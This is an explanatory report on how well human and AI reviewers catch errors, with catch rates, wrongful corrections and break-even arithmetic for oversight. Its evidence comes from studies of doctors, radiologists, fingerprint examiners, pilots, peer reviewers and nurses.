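# How reliably people catch the errors of experts and of AI systems, and what this means for human oversight

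## What does it mean to catch errors reliably?

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means that a person can approve, correct or stop what an automated system does. For example, a radiologist rechecks a head scan on which software has marked a suspected bleed, a caseworker checks a benefit calculation before the money goes out, or a programmer reads code that a language model wrote. Hospitals, public agencies and companies treat these people as a safeguard, and the European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk. Auditors, proofreaders and second readers of X-rays have checked other people's work since long before AI existed.

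Staff at the European Data Protection Supervisor, the privacy watchdog for the EU's own institutions, warn in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that putting a human into a decision process does not by itself produce better outcomes. They call oversight effective only if it has a tangible, positive effect on results. Langer, Baum and Schlicker's *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024) similarly requires oversight to reliably reduce the risks that come with the system. Both definitions compare outcomes with and without the reviewer. That comparison has to count both the errors a reviewer removes and the errors a reviewer adds, because overseers can introduce inaccuracies and biases of their own, as *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) points out.

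### Approving and watching

Overseers do one of two rather different jobs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the field's usual labels: a human in the loop approves each decision, while a human on the loop monitors the system and steps in on exceptions. (People "over the loop" set objectives and review aggregate performance.)

Catch and miss rates are easiest to define for the approver, who has to give a verdict on every output and so either catches each error or lets it pass at a definite moment. The watcher gives no verdict on most of what the system does. Actions go ahead unless the watcher objects, so an error can get through because nobody was looking. The watcher also needs some signal that separates a bad action from one that is merely unusual. Before anyone can define these rates for a watcher, somebody must decide what counts as one output and how late an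 error can be noticed and still count as caught.

Timing also distinguishes two kinds of oversight. Gaube and colleagues use "real-time oversight" for changes to a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient. In "systemic oversight", developers review many cases over days or weeks and then retrain or redesign the system. This can lower the error rate in later cases, but it doesn't help the patient whose report was wrong.

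### Errors and rates

An error is an output that differs from the right answer by more than an agreed tolerance. People decide both what counts as the right answer and how large the tolerance is. In fiscal year 2024, for example, auditors of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), which helps low-income households in the United States buy food, counted a payment as wrong only if it was off by more than $56 (Chohlas-Wood, 2026, *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*).

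The choice of what counts as correct matters more when the work calls for judgement. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) studied how 12 experts with teaching experience checked an AI system that scores teaching videos from 1 to 5. One researcher set the reference scores after reading the experts' ratings and the AI's commentary, and an AI score counted as correct if it was within one point of the reference. This is a weak standard, though the detection results barely changed when the team rebuilt the reference in four other ways that left out the AI's comments.

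The base rate of error is the share of outputs that are wrong before anyone checks them. Measuring it requires inspecting a sample far more thoroughly than a routine reviewer could. For SNAP, state auditors draw a random sample of households each month, re-examine the files, interview the participants again and collect new information. The official error rate measures dollars rather than cases, so one large mistake can count as much as many small ones.

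A reviewer's catch rate is the share of real errors they notice and act on, and their miss rate is the share they don't. Their wrongful correction rate is the share of correct outputs they wrongly change or reject. Because the catch rate covers only wrong outputs and the wrongful correction rate covers only correct ones, neither is enough on its own to work out how a reviewer changes the total number of errors.

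A reviewer who rejects everything catches every error but is useless, because they also reject all the correct work. Real reviewers face a milder form of this tradeoff. Langer and colleagues describe it with signal detection theory, which psychologists use to explain how an observer tells a signal from noise. In this theory, a reviewer gathers evidence that an output is faulty and steps in once the evidence passes some threshold. A suspicious reviewer has a lower threshold than a trusting one, and so catches more errors but also spoils more correct work. To reduce one kind of mistake without increasing the other, a reviewer needs better evidence or more skill at judging it.

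A high catch rate can be misleading because a reviewer may also reject many correct answers. In an experiment reported in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026), one AI model produced answers, an AI reviewer accepted or rejected them, and the first model revised the rejected ones. A model reviewing its own answers detected the largest share of errors, but it also rejected 35% of the correct answers, and accuracy did not significantly improve. A reviewer from a different model family detected fewer errors but led to the only significant improvement in accuracy.

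### Why researchers plant errors

In ordinary work, nobody knows the catch rate because nobody knows how many errors got through. *To Err Is Human* (2025) evaluated an AI checker for published AI papers. Human annotators reviewed all 316 possible mistakes that the checker reported and decided which were real, but this review couldn't show which mistakes the checker had missed. So the researchers also inserted 90 mistakes, six in each of 15 altered copies of papers, and counted how many the checker found.

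Planted errors are known mistakes put into material on purpose to measure whether reviewers find them. Software engineers took up the method in the 1970s. Suppose a tester finds 15 of 20 planted bugs, plus 30 bugs that nobody planted. If real bugs are as easy to find as planted ones, the tester has found three-quarters of the real bugs, and about ten remain.

Real bombs and guns are so rare in hand luggage that airports can hardly use them to measure how reliably a screener catches threats. A system called threat image projection therefore inserts stored X-ray images of weapons into the pictures of passengers' bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum have to retrain and pass a test before they go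 back to work. People miss more threats when threats are rare, so planting extra ones can change the hit rate it is meant to measure. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* tests whether planted targets help people find the rare real ones.

All of this depends on planted errors resembling real ones, and often they don't. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 professional screeners rate 600 of the projected images. By their ratings, 34% showed either a visible artefact or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. Most of the flawed images showed trays of loose items, where 65% had a flaw, compared with 8% for threats projected into bags. Errors planted in text can also be unrealistic. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) used a language model to plant contradictions in scientific papers, and when people rated 50 of these contradictions, 34% did not fit the sentences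 around them. Catch rates for such errors probably overstate how often people catch real ones.

Results also depend on which errors are planted. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through leading AI models and two commercial review tools. The best system caught 71 errors, the worst caught 30, and together they caught 93. The seven that every system missed were all places where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake, so a test with more deletions would presumably have given lower scores. Litvak did not measure false positives, so the best system could be an excellent reviewer or one that flags nearly everything.

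Dong and colleagues measured both how often experts caught errors and how often they rejected correct scores. They replaced some of the AI's scores with false ones, at least two points off, without telling the experts. The experts disagreed with the 26 planted errors in 44% of their ratings and with correct AI scores in 10%. The catch rate rose from 29% for errors of two points to 55% for errors of four. The experts then revised 21% of their own earlier ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Experts who distrusted a planted score were right to keep their own rating, though Dong and colleagues interpret the low revision rates as a gap between noticing errors and acting on them.

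### When review lowers the number of errors

Let *e* be the base rate of error, *c* the catch rate and *f* the wrongful correction rate. Assume for now that reviewers put right every error they catch and that all errors cost the same. A share *e* of the outputs is wrong, and the reviewer misses 1 − *c* of those. A share 1 − *e* is right, and the reviewer spoils *f* of those. The error rate after review is therefore

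*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

which is lower than *e* only if

*e* · *c* > (1 − *e*) · *f*

The left side is the errors the reviewer removes, and the right side is the errors the reviewer introduces. For example, suppose a reviewer who catches 60% of errors and wrongly changes 2% of correct outputs reviews 1,000 decisions from each of two systems.

| Per 1,000 decisions | System wrong 5% of the time | System wrong 1% of the time |
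|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 50 | 10 |
| Errors caught and put right | 30 | 6 |
| Errors missed | 20 | 4 |
| Errors introduced by the reviewer | 19 | about 20 |
| Errors after review | 39 | about 24 |

The same reviewer reduces the first system's errors but more than doubles the second's. Review reduces errors only when the system's error rate *e* is above *f* / (*c* + *f*), where *c* is the catch rate and *f* is the wrongful correction rate. Here that threshold is about 3.2%. Even a reviewer who caught all ten of the second system's errors would introduce about 20 new ones. With a catch rate of 60%, review would reduce that system's errors only if the wrongful correction rate fell below about 0.6%, or one in 165 correct decisions.

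The break-even point is much higher for the experts in the video study. If they had acted on every disagreement, they would have caught 44% of the wrong scores and wrongly changed 10% of the correct ones. At those rates, their corrections would reduce the total number of errors only if the system were wrong more than 18.5% of the time. The error rate in the test was higher than that, since 26 of the 106 scores in the comparison (about 25%) were planted errors. With a system that errs one time in twenty, the same people would remove 22 errors per 1,000 scores and add 95.

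The assumption that reviewers fix the errors they catch is generous. In the experiment with AI reviewers, only 15% of the self-reviewing model's rejections led to a useful repair, compared with 43% for the reviewer from another model family. If people fix only a share *r* of the errors they catch, the left side of the condition shrinks to *e* · *c* · *r*. The right side can shrink too. The self-reviewing model rejected 18 correct answers, but these mistakes did little damage because the first model returned 15 of the answers unchanged. The worked example also holds *c* fixed as errors become rarer, whereas in practice catch rates tend to fall. A second reviewer adds little if they miss the same errors as the first.

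Planners often have to guess these rates. Chohlas-Wood simulated a second check on SNAP cases before payment, assuming that an ordinary check succeeds 50% of the time and a check guided by an AI flag 80% of the time. The simulated reviewers never turn a correct payment into a wrong one, so *f* is zero and review can only help. A false flag only takes five minutes of their time. The main finding, that AI flags make review cheaper, held when Chohlas-Wood varied the success rates, but those variations also left out wrongful corrections.

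### When a missed error costs more than a false alarm

Errors usually differ in how much harm they do. If a missed error does *w* times as much harm as a wrongful correction, review reduces total harm when *w* · *e* · *c* > (1 − *e*) · *f*. For the system that errs 1% of the time, review catches six errors for about every 20 it introduces, so it reduces total harm once a missed error is more than 3.3 times as harmful as a wrongful correction.

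Medical statisticians call the same sum "net benefit". *The F score ranks diagnostic tests and prediction models inconsistently* (Assel and Vickers, 2025) bases the weight on the risk of cancer at which a doctor would order a biopsy. A doctor who says 10% accepts odds of one to nine, which implies that a delayed diagnosis is nine times worse than a needless biopsy. Net benefit is then the share of patients correctly flagged minus one-ninth of the share wrongly flagged. With this weight, the reviewer of the 1% system has a net benefit of 0.0038. That is equivalent to catching about four errors per 1,000 decisions and spoiling no correct ones, even though review more than doubles the number of errors.

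Which checker is best also depends on how common errors are. Assel and Vickers compared four hypothetical cancer tests using the same nine-to-one weighting. When 20% of patients have the disease, the best test finds 99% of cancers and wrongly flags 53% of healthy patients. When 9% have it, a different test is best, one that finds only 60% of cancers and wrongly flags 10% of healthy patients. Similarly, a reviewer who suits an error-prone system may be too suspicious for a successor that makes fewer errors.

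The harm a false alarm does depends on what happens next. If it leads to a second look, such as opening a suitcase, it wastes a few minutes. But if the reviewer's decision is final, a false alarm replaces a correct decision with a wrong one, which may do as much harm as missing an error.

Checking takes time even if the reviewer never spoils correct work. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models the checking of AI drafts as a search. In one example, it takes an average of five minutes to find an existing defect, ten minutes to repair it, and ten hours to deal with it if it is missed. Checking is then not worth the time once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are defective. It is hard to establish that a system's defect rate is that low, because showing it with 95% confidence requires auditing 352 drafts of the same kind and finding no defects.

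## How often do trained professionals make consequential errors?

For more than 70 years, researchers have measured how often doctors, radiologists, fingerprint examiners and the specialists who write exam questions make errors. The error rates they report range from about 0.2% to about 40%. Differences in skill and difficulty explain some of that range, but much of it comes from the denominator the researchers chose and how thoroughly they looked for errors. The rates also depend on whether they counted every error or only consequential ones, meaning those that hurt someone or would have changed an important decision, such as a patient's treatment.

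### Missed and delayed diagnoses

*Diagnostic Errors Are Common in Seriously Ill Hospitalized Adults* (Colliver, 2024) describes one of the largest studies of diagnostic error. Andrew Auerbach and colleagues randomly selected 2,428 patients from more than 24,000 at 29 American academic medical centres who, in 2019, had either died in hospital or moved to intensive care after admission. Two trained physicians read each patient's record, and a third settled disagreements. They judged that 550 patients (23%) had a missed or delayed diagnosis, and that the error contributed to harm in 436 patients (18%) and to 121 of the 1,863 deaths (about one in 15).

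Something had already gone badly for these patients, so an error was more likely than usual. Jeffrey Schnipper, the study's senior author, said in a press release from Brigham and Women's Hospital that the study does not show how often diagnostic errors occur in hospital overall.

Schnipper also worked on *Adverse diagnostic events in hospitalised patients* (Dalal, Plombon and colleagues, 2025), which does estimate the overall frequency, though only for one hospital. The team reviewed 675 of 9,147 general medicine patients. They included every patient who had moved to intensive care but only 2.4% of those with no sign of trouble, then weighted each group by its real size. They estimated that 7.2% of all the patients suffered a harmful diagnostic error and 1.1% a severely harmful one.

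Marx, Hofmann and colleagues (2026), in *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients*, found somewhat more when they reviewed randomly ordered admissions at five Swiss hospitals. Of 347 patients, 52 (15%) had a diagnostic error and 43 (12%) were harmed by it. For eight of the 43, the harm was inconvenience or dissatisfaction, while five patients (1.4% of the total) died, suffered permanent disability or came close to dying.

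*Prevalence of harmful diagnostic errors in hospitalised adults* (Gunderson, Bilan and colleagues, 2020) pooled 22 studies with 80,026 patients and found a rate of 0.7%, a tenth of Dalal and colleagues' estimate, although both count harmful errors among hospital patients in general. Dalal and colleagues say that the usual ways of monitoring harm in hospitals underestimate harmful diagnostic errors, and Gunderson and colleagues call 0.7% a minimum. Reviewers presumably find more missed diagnoses when they search a record specifically for them, with a questionnaire designed for the purpose.

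Trained reviewers often disagree about what counts as a diagnostic error. Working alone, the two Swiss reviewers gave the same verdict on 86% of patients, but in nearly all of those cases they agreed that there was no error. Both reported an error in only 18 cases. They disagreed on another 48, and the team later classed 32 of those 48 as errors.

In general practice, too, the final rate depends on the rule for settling disagreements between reviewers. For *Incidence, origins and avoidable harm of missed opportunities in diagnosis*, Cheraghi-Sohi, Holland and colleagues (2021) had pairs of doctors review about 2,060 consultations at 21 English practices. At least one doctor saw a missed opportunity to diagnose correctly in 207 consultations (10%), but both did so independently in only 35 (1.7%). After discussing the flagged cases, they agreed on 89, which gives the published rate of 4.3%.

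The English denominator also includes many consultations in which there was nothing new to diagnose. Excluding the 932 in which the first reviewer found no new diagnosis would raise the rate from 4.3% to about 8%. Of the missed opportunities, 37% led to moderate or severe harm, and counting only those would lower the rate to about 1.6% of all consultations.

Autopsies can show more reliably than medical charts whether doctors missed a diagnosis. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* (Brady, 2016) cites a Mayo Clinic study of 100 patients who died in intensive care. Autopsies revealed that doctors had missed a major diagnosis in 26 of them. In 16 of these cases, knowing the diagnosis might have led to different treatment and longer survival, while in the other ten it would probably have made no difference to treatment.

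Researchers can also look for errors in the pattern of hospital visits. *Potential Diagnostic Error for Emergency Conditions, Mortality, and Healthy Days at Home* counted a potential diagnostic error in 11,884 of 122,289 stroke admissions, or 9.7%. Some of those patients had gone to an emergency department for unrelated reasons, so the researchers subtracted a background rate of 4.0% and reported 5.7%. This method covers far more patients than anyone could review by hand, but it cannot show whether the doctor made a mistake in any particular case.

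### Why radiologists have two error rates

Brady gives two often-cited error rates for radiologists, 3–5% in everyday work and 30% in retrospective studies. The two are compatible because the lower rate is a share of all the scans a radiologist reads, most of which are normal, while the higher rate comes from studies in which researchers go back to scans they know to be abnormal.

Suppose a radiologist reads 1,000 scans, of which 100 show disease. The radiologist misses the disease in 30 of those and reports disease in 10 of the 900 normal scans. That makes 40 wrong reports, an error rate of 4%, but 30% of the patients with disease got a false all-clear. The 30% matters more to a patient with a tumour. A hospital manager deciding whether to pay for second readings needs the 4% as the base rate of error, because using the 30% would overestimate the number of wrong reports more than sevenfold.

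Measured error rates depend on how researchers establish the truth, as well as on the denominator. Brady describes a study in which radiologists re-examined earlier mammograms of women with breast cancer. They found evidence of cancer on 41% of the images when they did not know about the diagnosis and on 75% when they did. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, because people who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. A study that uses informed reviewers will therefore count some cancers as the original radiologist's errors even though a careful colleague would also have missed them.

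Error counts miss most errors when few scans are checked a second time. Ivanovic, Broadhead and colleagues (2024), in *Shift Volume Directly Impacts Neuroradiology Error Rate*, found 643 errors in seven years of brain and spine scans at one American centre, or 2.36 per 1,000 scans. They took the errors from a quality-assurance database, which covered amended reports and a few randomly chosen scans that radiologists re-read on each shift. But they divided by every scan the department had interpreted, the great majority of which nobody checked again, and they acknowledge that they detected only a fraction of the errors. By contrast, in a study that Brady cites, specialist neuroradiologists re-read brain scans that general radiologists had reported and found major discrepancies in 13%.

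Brady prefers the word "discrepancy" for many such cases because there is often no independent proof of who was right. In a study at Massachusetts General Hospital, three experienced radiologists re-read 60 abdominal and pelvic scans without seeing the original reports. They had a major disagreement with a colleague's earlier reading 26% of the time and with their own earlier reading 32% of the time. When two readings contradict each other, at least one must be wrong, but comparing them doesn't show which.

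Most discrepancies are also relatively minor. *Accuracy of Provisional Reports by Radiology Residents on Call* (2026) compared trainees' reports on 993 urgent scans with the judgement of senior radiologists. The seniors disagreed with something in 14.5% of the reports. They considered 5.6% of the reports wrong in a way that would change the patient's treatment, and 1.8% fell into the most serious category.

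### Polyps that a second colonoscopy finds

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. "Advanced" adenomas are the most likely to become cancerous. Researchers measure how many adenomas a doctor misses by repeating the examination on the same patient and counting those found only the second time.

*Predictive factors for missed adenoma on repeat colonoscopy* reports miss rates for 441 patients whose bowels had not been clean enough for a good view the first time. The rates are therefore probably higher than in ordinary practice, but the study clearly shows how one set of examinations can yield very different rates.

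| What counts as a miss | Number missed | Out of | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient with at least one missed adenoma | 187 | 441 patients | 42.4% |
| An adenoma | 386 | 1,079 adenomas | 35.8% |
| An advanced adenoma | 24 | 127 advanced adenomas | 18.9% |
| A patient with a missed advanced adenoma | 24 | 441 patients | 5.4% |

The doctors missed something in more than two-fifths of these patients, and missed something dangerous (an advanced adenoma) in one patient in 20. A hospital could truthfully report either figure. The second sounds much better, mainly because most patients had no advanced adenoma to miss. The doctors missed almost one in five of the advanced adenomas that were present.

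Error rates also vary between studies of the same task. The review *One in three adenomas could be missed by white-light colonoscopy* estimates a miss rate of about a third in routine practice, while older pooled estimates are closer to a quarter. *The Role of Computational Models in the Detection of Colorectal Carcinoma* cites a miss rate of 40% for routine colonoscopy. It also notes that measuring misses by repeating the examination has a weakness, because doctors may learn from the first examination or behave differently during the second. The second doctor also misses some adenomas, so the true miss rate is likely to be higher than the measured one.

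### Fingerprints and the problem of "inconclusive"

Forensic examiners compare a mark from a crime scene with a print from a known person and decide whether both came from the same source. According to *Forensic Comparison and Matching of Fingerprints*, some practitioners used to call the method infallible. Systematic tests of that claim are fairly recent. In ordinary casework nobody knows for certain who left the mark, so researchers run "black-box" studies, which measure examiners' answers but not how they reached them. In the basic design, described in *Hierarchical Bayesian non-response models for error rates in forensic black-box studies*, researchers prepare pairs of samples and know which ones share a source, but do not tell the examiners.

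In the best-known study of this kind, published in 2011, Bradford Ulery and colleagues worked with the FBI Laboratory to give 169 fingerprint examiners about 100 pairs of prints each. The examiners wrongly declared a match in 0.1% of comparisons between prints from different sources, and wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons between prints from the same source. When other participants independently examined the same pairs, they caught all of the false matches and most of the false exclusions.

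About seven months later, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues retested 72 of the examiners on 25 fingerprint pairs each that they had already seen (*Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, 2012). The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications and 90.1% of their exclusions. When they changed their minds, they mostly switched to "inconclusive".

Later studies of palm prints and firearms also found higher rates of false negatives than false positives. In a palm print test described in *Interpol review of fingermarks and other body impressions 2019*, 226 examiners made 12,279 decisions, with a false positive rate of 0.7% and a false negative rate of 9.5%. *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* reports 8,640 deliberately difficult comparisons by 173 examiners. They wrongly linked about 0.7% of bullets and 0.9% of cartridge cases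 to the same gun, and wrongly ruled out a link for 2.9% of bullets and 1.9% of cartridge cases. About four-fifths of the examiners made no errors on bullets, and a small group made most of the errors, so the average error rate is not typical of individual examiners.

False positives are rarer than false negatives partly because examiners require strong evidence before declaring a match, which makes sense if convicting an innocent person is the worst outcome. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility* warns that an examiner who lowers this threshold because the rest of the police case looks strong puts innocent suspects at greater risk. It adds that little is known about what thresholds examiners use in real cases, which is a reason for caution in applying the test results to courtrooms.

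All of these rates also depend on how researchers count "inconclusive" answers. Suppose examiners compare 100 pairs of prints from different people. They correctly exclude 59, wrongly identify one, and call the other 40 inconclusive. If researchers treat the inconclusive answers as acceptable, the error rate is 1%. If they drop those answers, it is one in 60, or 1.7%. If they count them as errors because the examiner failed to exclude someone who did not leave the mark, it is 41%.

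Some people argue that an inconclusive answer should not count as an error, because the examiner has not asserted anything false. Some marks are too smudged for any honest examiner to decide, and treating caution as an error would encourage guessing. Critics respond that the researchers know the right answer for every pair, and that an examiner can get a very low error rate by calling all the hard pairs inconclusive. This matters especially if examiners are more willing to say "inconclusive" in a test than at work, because the test's error rate would then leave out the comparisons they are most likely to get wrong.

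Both sides have a point, because an inconclusive answer can result from either a poor mark or a poor examiner. Researchers could try to separate the two by checking whether most other examiners reached a definite and correct decision on the same pair. Without that check, a study is most informative if it reports identifications, exclusions and inconclusive answers separately for matching and non-matching pairs, rather than combining them into a single percentage.

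### Wrong answers in the answer key

Experts also make mistakes when they write the questions and answers used to test AI models. If the answer key is wrong, models lose marks for correct answers and gain them for making the same mistake as the expert.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) describes a test of difficult questions from specialists in many fields. Reviewers checked the submissions but did not have to verify a solution fully if that would take more than five minutes. Since the questions were meant to be hard even for experts, this rule must have left many answers unverified. The organisers later paid people to report errors and recruited students from leading American universities to solve a sample of the questions in full.

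FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were likely wrong. If so, an AI model that answered every question in those subjects correctly would score about 70% on them. The estimate does not cover the exam's other subjects. *HLE-Verified* (2026), which cites the estimate, presents a corrected version of the exam and argues that faulty questions distort both models' accuracy scores and measurements of how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

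Simpler exams seem to contain fewer errors, though the evidence is thin. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked the multiple-choice answers in three statistics exams before using the exams to test AI models. It found two wrong answers among 73 questions (2.7%), both in the 25-question high-school exam. However, the researchers looked closely only at questions that no more than one model had answered "correctly", so they would have missed any wrong answer that several models agreed with.

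Question writers can catch some of their own errors if they have to work more slowly. *Benchmarks in Leipzig* (2026) required contributors to write out full solutions to their mathematical questions, and in several cases this exposed a mistake and changed the answer. Other errors came to light when contributors read one another's solutions or the replies of AI models. Published proofs contain mistakes too, even though mathematicians write out every step they consider necessary. "Several cases" is too vague to give an error rate, but the experience suggests that an expert's first answer to a hard question is noticeably less reliable than the answer that remains after checking.

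### Why there is no single expert error rate

In medicine and forensic science, professionals more often overlook something than report something that isn't there. Brady estimates that 60–80% of radiologists' errors occur because they fail to notice an abnormality that is visible in retrospect. When doctors in the hospital studies made errors, they mostly reached the right diagnosis too late or not at all, and fingerprint examiners wrongly excluded many more matches than they wrongly declared. But the balance depends partly on how much evidence people require before they report something, and screening mammography produces a great many false alarms.

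Measured error rates also rise when researchers search more thoroughly. A structured search of patient records finds more errors than general monitoring, and a specialist's second reading finds more than a quality-assurance database. Some of the extra findings are real errors that the less thorough method missed, and others reflect differences of opinion or hindsight. Researchers can seldom tell exactly how many are real errors, except in black-box studies, where they know the correct answers in advance but the task is artificial.

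A person's error rate also varies. In Ivanovic and colleagues' data, radiologists made 1.59 detected errors per 1,000 scans on shifts with up to 26 scans and 2.58 on busier shifts. The researchers did not adjust for how complex the scans were, so the difference may not be due to workload alone. Difficult cases also raise the rate. Professions count errors in such different units that some comparisons between them make no sense. An observer in an airline cockpit, for example, counts deviations from procedure on each flight, most of which do not affect where or how the aircraft lands.

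It would therefore be misleading to compare an AI system that is wrong on 10% of ordinary cases with doctors who "are wrong 23% of the time". The doctors' figure comes from patients who died or deteriorated, and at least two physicians reviewed each record to produce it. A fair comparison would give the system and the doctors the same patients, judge both by the same standard, and count harmful errors separately.

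## How often does a second professional catch the first one's errors?

Airlines put two pilots in the cockpit partly so that each can catch the other's mistakes. One pilot flies while the other monitors by reading out checklists, calling out altitudes and speeds, and speaking up when something looks wrong. To find out how well this works, Ben Berman, an airline pilot and researcher, sat in the spare cockpit seat on 60 routine flights at three airlines and noted every deviation from written procedures that he could see. He recorded 899, an average of 15 per flight. Dismukes and Berman (2010), in *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit*, report that somebody caught and corrected only 18% of them.

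The other pilot made 63% of those corrections. The rest came from the pilot responsible for the deviation or from someone else, such as an air traffic controller. The other pilot therefore caught only about one deviation in nine.

Many of the deviations were not serious errors, though. In 137 cases, a pilot left out the call "1,000 feet to go" before the aircraft levelled off, or made it late. Berman and Dismukes (2010), in *Designing a Better Error Trap*, accept that a pilot who is busy with the radio may sensibly let this call wait. In a sample of 31 of the flights, 89% of deviations had no discernible consequence. Dismukes and Berman also cite two higher catch rates from other research, 36% in airline flight audits that probably ignored the most trivial lapses, and 63% in a flight simulator, which cannot fully reproduce the pressures of a real flight.

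The catch rate depended heavily on the kind of deviation. Crews caught 35% of deviations in primary procedures such as flying, navigating and setting up systems (111 of 314), 14% of those in checklist use (28 of 194) and 6% of those in monitoring (22 of 391). Someone corrected 14 of 18 wrong entries in the panel that controls the autopilot, but only one of 113 omitted verifications. A wrong autopilot entry soon shows in what the aircraft does, whereas a skipped verification usually has no visible effect because the setting was right anyway. Pilots therefore get little warning that their checking has become careless. On one flight the first officer forgot to switch the pressurisation system to the correct mode, and the crew did not notice the error when they ran two checklists that both covered that panel.

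Catch rates also differed by rank. Monitoring captains caught 27.9% of the deviations first officers made while flying, but monitoring first officers caught only 12.1% of captains'. The two ranks made about the same number of deviations, so there is no sign that first officers were more careless. Berman, watching from the spare seat, could not tell whether a silent pilot had missed the deviation or had noticed it and said nothing. Simulator studies cited by Dismukes and Berman suggest both happen. The most common reason pilots gave for not challenging an error was that they had seen it but thought it too minor to mention, and the next most common was that they had not seen it. Captains tended to give commands, while first officers tended to hint and were less likely to speak up when the error would make the captain lose face.

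Accident reports make the second pilot look much worse. *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety* (Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes, 2002) cites a US government study that found inadequate monitoring or challenging in 84% of 37 accidents caused by crews. But this figure isn't a miss rate, because when a pilot catches an error in time there is usually no accident to investigate.

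### Journal reviewers and planted errors

Berman could count only the deviations he happened to see. Medical journals have run a more controlled test by sending peer reviewers papers with planted errors.

In *Who Reviews the Reviewers?* (1998), William Baxt and colleagues had 203 reviewers assess a paper about an invented migraine drug trial. The paper contained ten major errors. The 117 reviewers who recommended rejection found 39% of the major errors on average, and the 15 who recommended acceptance found 17%. About two-thirds of all the reviewers did not notice that the results failed to support the paper's conclusions.

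In the same year Godlee et al. added eight weaknesses to a paper that the *BMJ*, a general medical journal, had already accepted, and sent it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two of the eight. Hiding the authors' names from some reviewers and requiring some to sign their reports did not change how many weaknesses they found.

The largest of these experiments gave similar results. Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent 607 *BMJ* reviewers three papers, one after another, each with nine major errors. Between 418 and 522 reviewers examined each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. On average, reviewers found 2.58 of the nine errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%. Some reviewers received short training after the first paper, but it made little difference.

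These figures count only the errors that reviewers wrote down, and a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to look for eight more. In a letter to Times Higher Education, a reviewer whom the *BMJ* had tested recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering more comments if the editors wanted them. But stopping early can't explain most of the misses. Reviewers who did not recommend rejection had more reason to list what needed fixing, yet Schroter and colleagues found that they reported fewer errors. The error that reviewers caught most often was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. Over 60% of those who recommended rejection reported it, compared with under 40% of those who did not.

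Editors rarely rely on a single reviewer. If each reviewer independently catches 30% of the major errors, two reviewers will together catch 51% and three will catch 66%. These figures depend heavily on the assumption of independence, which is usually false.

### The arithmetic of two checkers

Correlated errors are errors that two checkers, or a maker and a checker, tend to make on the same cases. Suppose the first checker misses a share *m*₁ of errors, the second misses a share *m*₂, and the correlation between their misses is *r*. The share that both miss is

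*m*₁*m*₂ + *r* · √(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁) · *m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The first term is what two unrelated checkers would both miss by chance. The second is the covariance, the extra overlap that arises because they tend to miss the same errors. It equals the correlation multiplied by the standard deviations of two yes-or-no outcomes. If each checker misses 20% of errors, the formula gives these results:

| Correlation *r* | Errors both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
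|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 80% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 60% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 40% |
| 1 | 20% | 0% |

An organisation that tested its checkers one at a time would measure an 80% catch rate for each of them in every row. Those tests would not reveal that the second checker catches only 40% of the errors the first one misses when *r* is 0.5. To find that out, the organisation would have to give both checkers the same cases and count how often they both miss the same error.

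Misses can be correlated even if the checkers have never met, because some errors are harder to see than others. If half of all errors are so obvious that everyone catches them, and each checker misses 40% of the other half, then each checker misses 20% overall. Both miss 16% of the hard half, or 8% of all errors, which gives a correlation of 0.25. The *BMJ* reviewers caught some planted errors much more often than others, so their misses probably overlapped for this reason.

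Misses also become correlated when the second checker defers to the first. Suppose two checkers are equally skilled, but the second accepts the first one's verdict without really looking in half of all cases and judges the rest independently. The correlation between their misses is then 0.5, and in general it equals the share of cases in which the second checker defers. A blind second opinion, given without knowing the first verdict, is therefore more useful than a confirmation. Blinding prevents the second checker from simply agreeing, though it doesn't make hard errors easier to catch.

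### Nurses who check each other's doses

Many hospitals require two nurses to check a medicine before a patient receives it, especially if the drug is dangerous or the patient is a child. In an independent double check, each nurse separately checks that the drug, dose and patient are right. In a "primed" check, the first nurse tells the second what to expect, for example by naming the drug and dose while holding up the syringe.

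Nurses nearly always do primed checks rather than independent ones. At a children's hospital in Sydney, observers followed 298 nurses as they gave 5,140 doses. Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of those doses and explained in detail how to do one. Nurses did an independent check for 36 of them (1%), a primed check for 3,296 (92.5%), and an incomplete check or none for the rest.

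The mandatory double checks by a second nurse had no measurable benefit. Nurses made 72 errors per 100 doses with a double check and 71 per 100 without one. These rates are high because the researchers counted any departure from the prescription, the manufacturer's instructions or hospital policy, except wrong timing. Only 231 doses went without a full check, so the comparison is imprecise. After adjustment for differences between nurses, patients and circumstances, the result is consistent with anything from a one-third reduction in the odds of an error to a one-fifth increase. Each check took the second nurse more than six minutes.

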